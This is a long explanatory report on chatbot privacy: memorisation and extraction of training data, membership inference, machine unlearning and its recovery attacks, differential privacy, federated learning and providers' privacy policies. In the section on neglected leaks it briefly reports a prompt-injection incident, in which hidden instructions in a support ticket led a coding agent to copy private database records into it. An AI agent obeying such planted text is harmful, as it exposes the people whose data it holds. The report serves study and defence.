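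Some of Furukawa and Oprea's choices raise the figures. They put the personal details into the chatbot's answers, which post-training affects most directly, and their attacker could see the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, which the ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini app does not display. On the other hand, they used invented people, so no detail could have come from pre-training, and each person appeared only a few times.

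### Membership inference at scale

Membership tests check whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Strong versions require training many imitations of the model, which takes a lot of computation. Most earlier research on large models therefore used tests that needed less computation, and these often did little better than guessing. Researchers could not tell from these results whether the tests were too weak or the models revealed little about their training data.

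Hayes and colleagues, half of them at Google DeepMind, trained more than 4,000 models to test how reliably one can tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and each trained on a random half of a fixed collection of up to 100 million texts. For any text, the researchers could compare models that had seen it with models that had not, and use the difference to judge whether a new model had seen it. When models saw each text once, as in ordinary training, the AUC never reached 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

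The test did better when training departed from normal practice. The AUC was 0.74 for a model trained twice on half the data and 0.62 for one trained once on all of it. For another model, ten passes through the same data raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Larger models were more exposed when the amount of data stayed the same, but not consistently when the data grew with the model. Texts seen late in training were easier to identify, as in the experiments with inserted biographies.

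An outsider could not run this test on a commercial chatbot, because it requires training 128 comparable models. Its overall result is therefore useful as a rough upper limit on what tests that need less computing could achieve. The result for a single text could also change with the random order of training, so a test like this would not reliably show whether a person's letter was in the training data.

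Hayes and colleagues also checked whether they could extract the texts they identified as training data. Of the 1,000 texts that their test marked most strongly, 713 had been in the training data. The easiest of these to extract had about a one in 100,000 chance of being produced in a single attempt, so a 90% chance of producing it at least once would take about 230,000 attempts. The researchers found no link between how easy a text was to identify and how easy it was to extract.

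Detecting that a model was trained on a text is therefore a poor guide to whether a stranger could extract it. Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap for books in Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. Some 50-token passages had probabilities far too low for anyone to extract them by repeated sampling. Those probabilities were still high enough, compared with those for unseen books, to support concluding that the model had memorised the passages. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text extractable only if the model has demonstrably memorised it and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

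### What this means for users' conversations

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a commercial chatbot reveals its own users' conversations. Such a test is hard for outsiders because only the company and the user have the text of a private chat. Nasr and colleagues could recognise memorised text because it matched public web pages, but if ChatGPT produced a stranger's message about a divorce, the reader could not tell whether it was real or invented.

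The indirect evidence suggests that text like the genetics clinic's letter is at low risk. The letter would probably appear only once, and biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted only once were nearly undetectable. OpenAI and Anthropic remove duplicated text, and filters would probably catch at least some of the names. In post-training, the letter would usually serve only as context for the answer. Wei and colleagues also inserted artificial chats between characters with set personalities. Given a username and ten descriptions, the model did little better than chance at picking the right one.

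Other features of post-training increase the risk. It comes last, and models forget less of what they see late in training. Developers may also go through the data several times, so a letter that appears once may affect the weights five times. Mireshghallah and Li cite a result in which fine-tuning raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%. They consider the danger from post-training real, though they think the danger from pre-training is overrated.

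Personal details may also be repeated much more often than whole conversations are. Someone who has ChatGPT write all their emails may give it the same name, employer and phone number in hundreds of chats, and ChatGPT may repeat them in its answers. Removing duplicate conversations would not remove these repeated details, because the emails differ. Wei and colleagues found that models trained only on differently worded versions of biographies could still reveal details from them. Furukawa and Oprea did not find that details that appeared more often were consistently easier to recover, but no detail in their data appeared more than ten times.

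The results for OpenAI's Privacy Filter suggest that filtering would remove only part of the risk. Furukawa and Oprea tried Microsoft's Presidio, a free tool that finds and masks personal details, on their chats. It handled email addresses fairly well but missed nearly half of the mentions of places.

It therefore seems very unlikely that a stranger could get one sibling's diagnosis out of ChatGPT because of one pasted letter. Recovering a heavy user's email address or employer is more plausible, though still difficult. The greatest risk is probably in small, specialised models. A hospital group that trained a chatbot with several passes over a few thousand of its patients' chats would be doing much the same as Furukawa and Oprea did.

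AI companies could replace much of this guesswork with measurements. Without exposing any real user, a company could add conversations by invented people to its real training data, as Wei and colleagues did with biographies, and publish how many of the invented people's details it could recover from the finished model.

### How much memorisation matters

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation and too little to more immediate threats. They counted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, using GPT-4.1 to sort them by the kind of leak they address:

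| Kind of leak | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training data coming out of a model | 48.4% |
| Chats exposed by the provider, through a breach or terms that users did not understand | 43.6% |
| A model working out personal facts from other information | 5.8% |
| Agents and connected tools passing on private data | 2.0% |
| A model collecting scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% |

The neglected kinds of leak depend little on memorisation. In one incident, an attacker hid instructions in a customer support ticket. A programming agent with access to the company's database followed the instructions and copied private data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. In another case, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pets' names are common answers to the security questions that websites use to reset passwords.

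Mireshghallah and Li's examples support their argument better than their count of papers does. Nearly as many papers address exposed chats as address memorisation, and their objection is that the papers on exposed chats mostly propose encryption or decentralised training, which large providers rarely use. The first category also includes research on model theft, which often has nothing to do with personal data. Agents that read email or databases barely existed for most of the decade, so few papers could have been about them.

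Measurements of actual leaks give them stronger support. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 42 chatbot websites, including ones for health, legal and educational questions, and found that 21 sent conversation titles to other companies' trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent email addresses, which can link the conversation to a person. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory feature shortened long chat histories but kept a disproportionate share of the riskiest diagnostic details. A company that receives a prompt through its tracker gets the complete text and doesn't need 230,000 attempts to read it.

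A website can remove a tracker and a company can delete its logs, but nobody can recall the data memorised by a model that thousands of people have downloaded, such as Llama or Qwen. The developer cannot add a filter to copies on other people's computers. Extraction methods also keep improving, so a model that seems safe at release may reveal more later. Furukawa and Oprea, for example, found a better way to search through a model's guesses. On the same Qwen2.5 model, their method put the right city among 50 guesses for 15.7% of people, compared with at most 8.6% for older methods.

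The reply is weaker for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can block a method of extraction, filter the output or withdraw the model. By late November 2025, users could no longer choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's app, although Ahmed and colleagues do not link this to their findings. Such fixes can be slow and incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

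Neither leaked conversations nor personal data extracted from a trained model can be recalled. When OpenAI took shared ChatGPT chats out of search results in 2025, a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 of them. Since both kinds of leak are irreversible, it is more useful to compare how likely each is and how much it exposes. On present evidence, stored conversations are the greater danger for most users of large chatbots. A breach can expose whole conversations along with their owners' names, while extraction from a model has so far yielded fragments of web pages, well-known books, and uncertain guesses about invented people.

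Memorisation is most worrying when a company trains on private conversations and then publishes the weights. Removing particular information from a finished model is difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three removal methods on the texts they had inserted, and all three also damaged the model's knowledge of similar texts they wanted to keep. A company that is unsure whether conversations are safe to use can leave them out and add them to a later model, but it cannot remove them from copies that other people already have.

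## Removing data from a model, and training with less exposure

If someone deletes the genetics clinic's letter from a chatbot's history and the company deletes its own copies, any model already trained on the letter does not change. The model's weights are stored in a separate file, and nobody can simply subtract the letter from them. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Machine Unlearning*. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights that the earlier steps produced. The letter affected its own step and, slightly, every step after it, and no efficient method exists for calculating that combined effect. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and inspecting the weights does not show whether the letter was used.

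The surest way to remove the letter from a model is to train the model again without it. Google trained its Gemma 2 model on 13 trillion tokens. To remove a 500-token letter, which is one part in 26 billion, Google would have to repeat the whole run. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) calls such retraining "very expensive", and no company could do it for every request.

Retraining costs much less if the letter entered the model only in post-training, because the company can go back to the pre-trained model it saved and repeat only the later stages. It can also collect many deletion requests and leave all the data they cover out of its next model, but people keep using the old model in the meantime.

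Machine unlearning aims for the same result as retraining a model without a given record, but with less computation. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. Under the strict standard set by Bourtoule and colleagues, a method counts as unlearning only if it produces the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as training without the record would.

### Exact unlearning by training in separate parts

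Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, which limits how much of a system any one record can affect. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Each model trains on its shard in slices, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice. The system answers questions by majority vote among the models. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer takes the one model that trained on it, restores the weights saved before the record's slice was added, and retrains from there without the record. The other models need no change because they did not train on it.

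With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed eight deletion requests 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, and 18 requests 2.5 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, SISA was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. A model trained on a twentieth of the data learns a difficult task poorly, though starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy.

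Sharding also stops saving time when too many deletion requests accumulate. If a developer with 20 shards handles 60 random requests together, on average only one shard will contain none of the records to be deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helps only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass that limit.

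*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Organisations train parts of the model separately on their own data, and the developer can later remove a part, for example when the right to use the data expires. This suits a hospital or publisher with a large collection better than a person who wants one conversation removed.

Even exact unlearning can expose the deleted data if the old model is still available. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) compared a model with a version retrained without certain records, and used the differences to steer the new model towards the missing text. They demonstrated this on simulated medical diagnoses. A company can delete an old model kept on its own servers, but not the copies others have downloaded if it published the weights.

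### Approximate unlearning

Most research on unlearning in language models concerns approximate unlearning, in which the developer modifies the model after training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, notes that some aim to remove the knowledge and others only to control what the model outputs.

Gradient ascent, a common method of removing data from a model, is training in reverse. The developer collects the text to remove and a sample of text to keep. Software adjusts the model's weights to make its predictions of the text to remove worse, while penalising changes in its predictions on the text to keep. The developer repeats this until the model no longer produces the unwanted text.

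In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning methods erase personal data. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and trained a DeepSeek model until it reproduced every detail. They then tried to remove selected details using five methods. After one of these, gradient ascent with a penalty, the model answered questions about the postcodes selected for removal with nonsense.

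The researchers then examined the probabilities the model gave to possible characters. Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so at each position they considered only one type and chose the least likely character. This recovered up to 97% of the postcode information, because gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking. The same method recovered nothing from a model trained without those details.

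Another method trained the model to refuse, for example by answering "I don't know". The model's forgetting score for years of birth was 82%, but it fell to 3% when the researchers restricted the model's output to plausible years. A method called negative preference optimisation resisted recovery better, but a wider search still came closer to the right postcodes than random guessing did.

The 97% figure comes from only five people's postcodes, and the model had memorised them perfectly, which is unlikely to happen with a letter that appears once. The recovery also requires access to the model's probabilities, so an ordinary ChatGPT user could not attempt it, but anyone who downloads a model can. Hu and colleagues consider their recovery techniques simple. They found that the settings that best resisted recovery tended to damage the model's other abilities.

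A company that says it has unlearned someone's data also needs a way to show it. The usual evidence is a membership test that does no better than chance, with an AUC near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this test on models retrained without the records in question. For a model retrained without certain book passages, the AUC was 0.257 when the test compared the removed passages with passages of a different kind, and 0.523 when it compared them with similar passages from the same source.

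Gulati and Wunder then tested three approximate methods for removing 200 records from a small Llama model, using a collection of scientific texts on which the membership test worked properly. To pass, a method had to bring the membership test close to chance and change the model's predictions on the removed records at least half as much as retraining did. It also had to leave predictions on other records almost unchanged and preserve the general quality of the model's predictions. No method passed at any setting. Some models passed the membership test only because unlearning had badly damaged them. A good membership score alone is therefore weak evidence that an approximate method has worked, though the study does not show that all such methods fail.

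Ordinary changes to a model can also bring removed knowledge back. Developers often compress models by storing each weight less precisely. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that after such compression, unlearned models retained about 89% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often gave the old and new weights the same value. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of their invented personal data, so this weakness may depend on the kind of information.

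Further training can also restore removed material. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with standard methods quickly regained the material when retrained on it. *BLADE* (2026) found that two stronger methods also weakened after a single pass through the removed data. These results matter less for privacy, because the researchers supplied the removed text themselves, and someone who already has the hospital letter has no need to extract it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that current methods mostly change the parts of a model's internal representation that further training most easily restores. Its own method changes other parts and resisted retraining better, mainly in tests on dangerous technical knowledge.

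### Output filters

A provider can keep personal data from reaching users without changing the model's weights. In the simplest design, software searches each draft answer for the protected data and, if it finds any, withholds the answer or has the model write another.

Hu and colleagues describe a more elaborate method. The developer trains a second model to memorise the text that the main model should no longer produce. Before choosing each token, the software subtracts a multiple of the second model's scores from the main model's scores. This makes tokens from the unwanted text unlikely and has little effect on other tokens. The data remains in the main model, and the developer has also created a second model trained to memorise it.

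Filters take effect quickly and cost little, but they work only while the company controls the software around the model. A name filter has to store the name, and it may also block answers about other people who share it.

OpenAI offers a remedy of this kind. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask it to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if they believe the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. The form asks for the details that appear and for links to ChatGPT conversations that contain them. The sibling in the genetics letter could use the form after finding an answer that includes their information, but probably could not link to a stranger's chat.

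### Removing duplicates and identifiers before training

Since data is hard to remove from a trained model, it is better to reduce what the model learns from it during training. One way is to remove duplicates from the training data, because repetition strongly increases memorisation. Software can compute a short code from each passage and delete duplicates, which have matching codes. To find near-copies, it compares how many short runs of words two documents share. Neither method removes details repeated in otherwise different texts.

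Developers also deliberately repeat some material. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the model of that name, says the company gave more weight to its better sources, so a single document could appear up to seven times in the training data, though most documents appeared fewer than three times.

Companies also remove or replace identifiers, as OpenAI does with its Privacy Filter. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of models for computer security teams, points out that a model cannot memorise an original name that is not in its training data. Replacing identifiers works with any model, but it gives no guarantee about anything the software misses.

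People can limit some of the exposure themselves before sending a prompt. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes tools that replace sensitive words on the user's device, or let a small local model handle the sensitive parts of a task. These tools can protect data from the provider itself. But they hide explicit identifiers better than they hide the meaning of a request, and stronger protection makes the answers less useful.

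### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training, whatever the record contains, so it does not depend on recognising what is sensitive.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. M is the training procedure, which must include some randomness, and S is any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

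Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here *e* is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how much including or omitting the record can raise the probability of any result. Delta (δ), which developers set close to zero, allows for cases that exceed this limit. If both were zero, no record could affect the result, and the model could not learn anything from its data.

Suppose epsilon is 2 and we ignore delta. An observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a company trained a model on the genetics letter, or odds of 1 to 99. Studying the model can multiply these odds by at most e², or about 7.4, so the new odds are at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. A starting probability of 50% could rise to about 88%. With epsilon at 8, a value researchers often use, 1% could rise to about 97%, so the guarantee alone would offer little assurance.

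These are worst-case upper limits, and real attacks usually reveal much less. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later computation on the result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again, so the limit holds however cleverly an observer studies the model.

Differential privacy does not replace deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that it still allows each record a small influence on the model, whereas unlearning requires a deleted record to have none.

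### How clipping and noise work

To train a language model with differential privacy, developers change how they adjust the weights. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each batch of examples, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions. In private training, it goes through these steps:

1. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
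2. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that exceed a fixed limit. This is called clipping. For a model with only two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) has a length of 5. If the limit is 1, clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for each weight.
4. It divides the result by the size of the batch and adjusts the weights.

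Clipping prevents an unusual example, such as a letter about a rare illness, from changing the model much more than any other. The noise then hides whether that example was in the training data. The software adds up the privacy used at each step to calculate the final epsilon.

Large batches make the noise less harmful, because the useful parts of many gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. For VaultGemma, Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch and set the noise for each weight at 0.61 times the clipping limit. Batches this large need a lot of computing power, and Google used 2,048 of its specialised chips to train a model with only 1 billion weights.

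### Protecting an example and protecting a person

The guarantee applies to a unit of data that the developer chooses. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 700 or 800 words. Sinha and McKenna explain in their September 2025 post, *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally reproduce a fact that appears in many.

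A person who has written thousands of messages to a chatbot is in that second position. Each message may mention the same employer, illness or address. In the worst case, the epsilons for the separate sequences add up. If epsilon is 2 for each sequence, the observer who starts at 1% could reach 36% if the person's data fills two sequences, and 80% if it fills three. For someone with a thousand sequences, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, even though the company can truthfully advertise an epsilon of 2.

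User-level differential privacy treats everything one person wrote as a single unit. The software combines the changes that the person's messages would make to the model, limits the size of the total and then adds random noise. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained language models this way in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* and found only a negligible loss of accuracy when there were enough users. Their models were of an older type and far smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

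Sinha and McKenna say user-level protection is the better choice when developers can tell which data belongs to which user. Chatbot companies can do this through people's accounts. But a company that disconnects conversations from accounts before training loses the information it needs to group them by user. It could replace each account with a random code, but that person's messages would then remain linked to one another. User-level protection also covers the person who typed a message more fully than the people mentioned in it. If three family members each ask a chatbot about the same sibling's diagnosis, the sibling's data counts as part of three users' contributions.

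### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and described it as the largest openly available language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, although it did detect some in every other Gemma model it tested.

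The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a similar-sized model that Google trained in the ordinary way, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The first three rows come from Google's report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), for which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and used software to check the claims in them.

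| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| General knowledge questions | 11% | 40% | 6% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43% | 52% | 28% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 40% | 50% | 39% |

Google says that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 may overstate how much privacy reduces usefulness, because Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods. But VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, even though it had probably trained on them and GPT-2 was released before they appeared.

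Ramesh and colleagues also used differential privacy only in fine-tuning, as a hospital might when adapting an existing model to its records. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, on new encyclopedia articles. For articles about AI, 32.9% of the original model's claims were correct, compared with 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8. In a smaller experiment with invented facts, models trained with an epsilon of 13 or less learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

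Private fine-tuning is partly meant to keep models from learning rare facts, since a model that cannot learn them cannot learn a patient's phone number either. But the models also stated more false facts, which is dangerous in medicine. *From Models to Services* reports that private fine-tuning performs nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. The two findings are compatible, because Ramesh and colleagues found that a model can score well on a common measure of quality, how well it predicts text, while its factual accuracy falls.

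Private pre-training does not protect data added later. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction* found that VaultGemma could still memorise texts inserted during fine-tuning. Protecting users' chats would therefore require differential privacy in post-training as well. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pre-trained model. Google's work since VaultGemma includes tools for private fine-tuning, which Sinha, McKenna and colleagues present in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026).

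### Federated and on-device learning

Federated learning lets a company train a shared model without collecting everyone's text in one database. In the original version, which Google introduced in 2016, the company sends the current model to people's phones. Each phone uses the text stored on it to calculate changes to the model's weights and sends back only those changes, which the company combines. The changes can still reveal something about the text, so federated learning needs differential privacy to give a strong privacy guarantee. In purely on-device learning, a phone adapts a model to its owner and sends nothing back, so other users do not benefit.

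Google uses federated learning for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reported that all of Gboard's neural network models for predicting the next word had differential privacy guarantees. Apple has used federated learning to personalise its keyboard and Siri's speech recognition.

On 2 October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a new design. Phones now encrypt and upload the training text itself, and a protected area of a server's processor decrypts it. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process the data. Outsiders can read those programs and confirm that they add noise. The decryption keys expire after a set time, so the data should then become unreadable.

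*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the design with 3.5 million phones in each group. People typed as fast with the new English model as with the previous one and corrected about as many suggestions. The new model used a third of the previous model's privacy budget, which measures how much training may reveal. The design requires trust in the protected hardware, whose security researchers have sometimes broken. So far, Google has used the design for models with up to 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

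### What providers say they use on conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic say that they remove duplicated text from training data. They and Google also describe filtering or removing personal details from conversations. OpenAI's form for keeping personal data out of answers applies to ChatGPT's output. These measures reduce the risk that a model will reveal personal data, but none sets a mathematical limit on what it can reveal about one user.

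As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to state that it trains its chatbot on users' conversations with differential privacy or federated learning, or that it removes individual users' data from finished chatbot models. Google's published guarantees cover the pre-training data of VaultGemma and Google's keyboard models, not Gemini chats. Large chatbot companies have the many millions of users that user-level protection needs, but private training would require more computing power and probably make answers less accurate. No one has publicly demonstrated it at the scale of a leading chatbot.

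## What users are told and what outsiders can check

Anyone who wants to know whether an AI company trains on their conversations, or removes names from them first, has to rely mostly on what the company publishes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, compares what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published about their chatbots. By some estimates, these six companies' chatbots have nearly 90% of the American market.

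### Six companies' privacy policies

The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other pages about the chatbot. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked from the sign-up screens, the chat window and the settings. They ended up with 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI.

They then sorted the contents into categories, such as what the company collects, how long it keeps the data and who else receives it. Most categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow and which requires a comprehensive privacy policy. The researchers took others from the GDPR and added new ones for AI training. They sorted by hand, with a second person reviewing each result, because they did not trust language models to do it accurately.

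The table gives their main findings. "Apparently" marks practices that the researchers inferred from incomplete or ambiguous wording.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | Explains how to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on teenagers' chats | Removes personal details before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not stated | Yes | Apparently | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes, after its 2025 change | Yes | No | No accounts under 18 | Says it may |
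| Google | Yes | Yes | No | If they opt in | Not stated |
| Meta | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Apparently | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Says it may |

Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training. The researchers counted Amazon among the six because a notice in its Nova chatbot told users that the company might keep their content to improve its services, "including AI models". Only Microsoft named the details it removes from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and said it also blurs faces in images.

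The main privacy policy nearly always left out practices that the company described on another page. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to these secondary pages. The researchers had trouble answering their own questions from so many documents, and thought an ordinary user might find it practically impossible.

The finding about children is less certain. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not say how they treated teenagers' chats, and the researchers concluded from this that the companies probably train on them. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text says Amazon allows users aged 13 and over, but its summary table says it does not. The text also says every company appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, though Anthropic and Google publish limits even for flagged and reviewed chats.

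The study's main limitation is that it examined policies and not practices. A company that says it "may" train on uploaded files might use very few of them or none. King and colleagues treat such wording as evidence that companies do train on these files unless they explicitly deny it. That is a sensible assumption for a user deciding what to upload, but it does not establish what happened to any particular file.

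In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, King says that someone who asks a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes could be classed as medically vulnerable and start seeing advertisements for medicines, and that the information could eventually reach an insurer. This example illustrates what the policies might permit, but the study did not trace any data to an insurer.

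Some of the findings are also out of date. OpenAI and Google have since described how they filter personal details, and Google has announced a separate training control for search history. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store code, has instead expanded its training on user data. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would train on the prompts and code snippets of individual users of its Copilot programming assistant unless they opted out. GitHub kept the settings of people who had already refused, and exempted business customers.

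### What users know about training

Many users do not know that companies can train models on their chats. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from June and July 2024 of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 54% did not know that a company could use what they typed to improve its model, and another 10% did not believe that companies did this. Only 14% knew that they could opt out.

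Two years later, DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026) reported that 53% of people did not know, or were not sure, that companies use conversations for training. According to 9to5Mac, the survey covered nearly 2,000 American adults. The similar figures do not show that awareness stayed the same, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and DuckDuckGo's included people who do not use AI. DuckDuckGo offers its own private chatbot, Duck.ai, so it benefits from public concern about other chatbots.

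People who have heard of training often misunderstand it. Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought that a chatbot remembers a user by adding past chats to its training data. Someone who believes this might switch off memory and assume they had also stopped their chats from being used for training, but the two settings are separate.

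People who don't know about the settings may still care about privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and they considered these conversations more sensitive than the contents of emails.

A training opt-out can make people feel less safe. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls by how much each would change their sense of protection. The training opt-out ranked last, and its odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation.

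Participants' comments suggest why. Some had not considered that a company might train on their conversations until they read about the opt-out. Others doubted it worked, or did not know whether training affected "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". About one participant in six thought no control could really protect them. The ratings compare the opt-out with deletion, so people may still prefer an opt-out to none.

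### How companies ask, and how many people refuse

In 2023, opting out of training in ChatGPT's settings also turned off chat history, so some people left training on to keep their history. Most of the people interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) had not heard of the opt-out, and none had found OpenAI's alternative method on their own. OpenAI later separated the two settings, but *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user who complained that OpenAI had renamed the control, leaving online guides out of date.

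OpenAI currently labels the setting that allows training on users' conversations "Improve the model for everyone". Users can find it in their profile, under settings and then data controls, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. King and colleagues argue that the label uses guilt to discourage people from opting out, since switching the setting off sounds like refusing to help others. The label is accurate but incomplete, because it mentions the benefit of training but not the use of people's conversations.

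Anthropic's 2025 pop-up for existing users had a large black "Accept" button for the new terms and a much smaller switch for training, already set to on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* calls this manipulative, because someone who clicks the obvious button also agrees to training. Anthropic says in *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) that users are always in control of the setting. Users could refuse on the same screen, which is easier than searching through menus. Two equally prominent buttons, one to allow training and one to refuse it, would have made the choice clearer.

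Mireshghallah and Li describe opt-outs in general as "deliberately complex". Outsiders can easily document the complexity, but they cannot see whether a company intended it. Internal tests comparing versions of a consent screen would be better evidence of intent.

No large chatbot company appears to have published how many of its users opt out. The best available figure comes from Kwesi and colleagues, who found that 14% of participants shown the training opt-out had used it in their own emotional conversations, compared with 46% of those shown the option to delete a conversation. Only about 160 people were shown each control, and all of them used chatbots for support, so the share in the general population could be quite different. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* reports that 10% of members did so when the music library AudioSparx let them opt out of a training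 deal with the AI company Stability AI.

These low rates are poor evidence that the rest agree. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data*, a report on a survey that the Austrian privacy group commissioned, found that few people actively wanted Meta to train on their data. noyb campaigns against this training, and fewer people will want something than would tolerate it. Meta notified all its EU users in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, but only 21% of noyb's respondents aged 16 to 30 and 48% of those over 60 remembered hearing from Meta.

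Many people agree to share their data for a purpose they support when someone asks them directly. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), 205 people in Switzerland used a chatbot built on Apertus, an open model, and almost 92% then chose to donate their conversations to a non-commercial project. Some participants saw a label describing how the data would be used, and some got a panel of detailed settings, but neither significantly changed the number who donated. An improvement would have been hard to detect because so many people were already willing. Participants who had the detailed settings used them to restrict what the project could do with their data.

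### What proof would require

Suppose the person with the genetics clinic's letter opts out of training, pastes the letter into a chatbot and deletes the conversation a week later. The settings page shows that the company recorded the opt-out, but not that it left the letter out of training. To confirm that the letter was left out, an outsider would need the dated history of the account's setting, a record of every conversation in the training data, and evidence that the company trained the model on that data and nothing else.

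Deletion is harder to check if the company has already made a de-identified copy, because that copy is no longer linked to the account. An auditor could search for the letter's text, but only if the user had kept it or the company had stored a hash, a code calculated from the text. An ordinary hash changes completely when a filter masks one name, so the search would have to compare short runs of words instead, as developers do when they look for near-duplicates.

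To check how well a company's software removes identifiers, an auditor would need to compare conversations before and after filtering and count the identifiers it missed. But then another person reads the unfiltered text, which is what the user wanted to avoid. Invented conversations would solve that problem, although they might be easier to filter than real ones.

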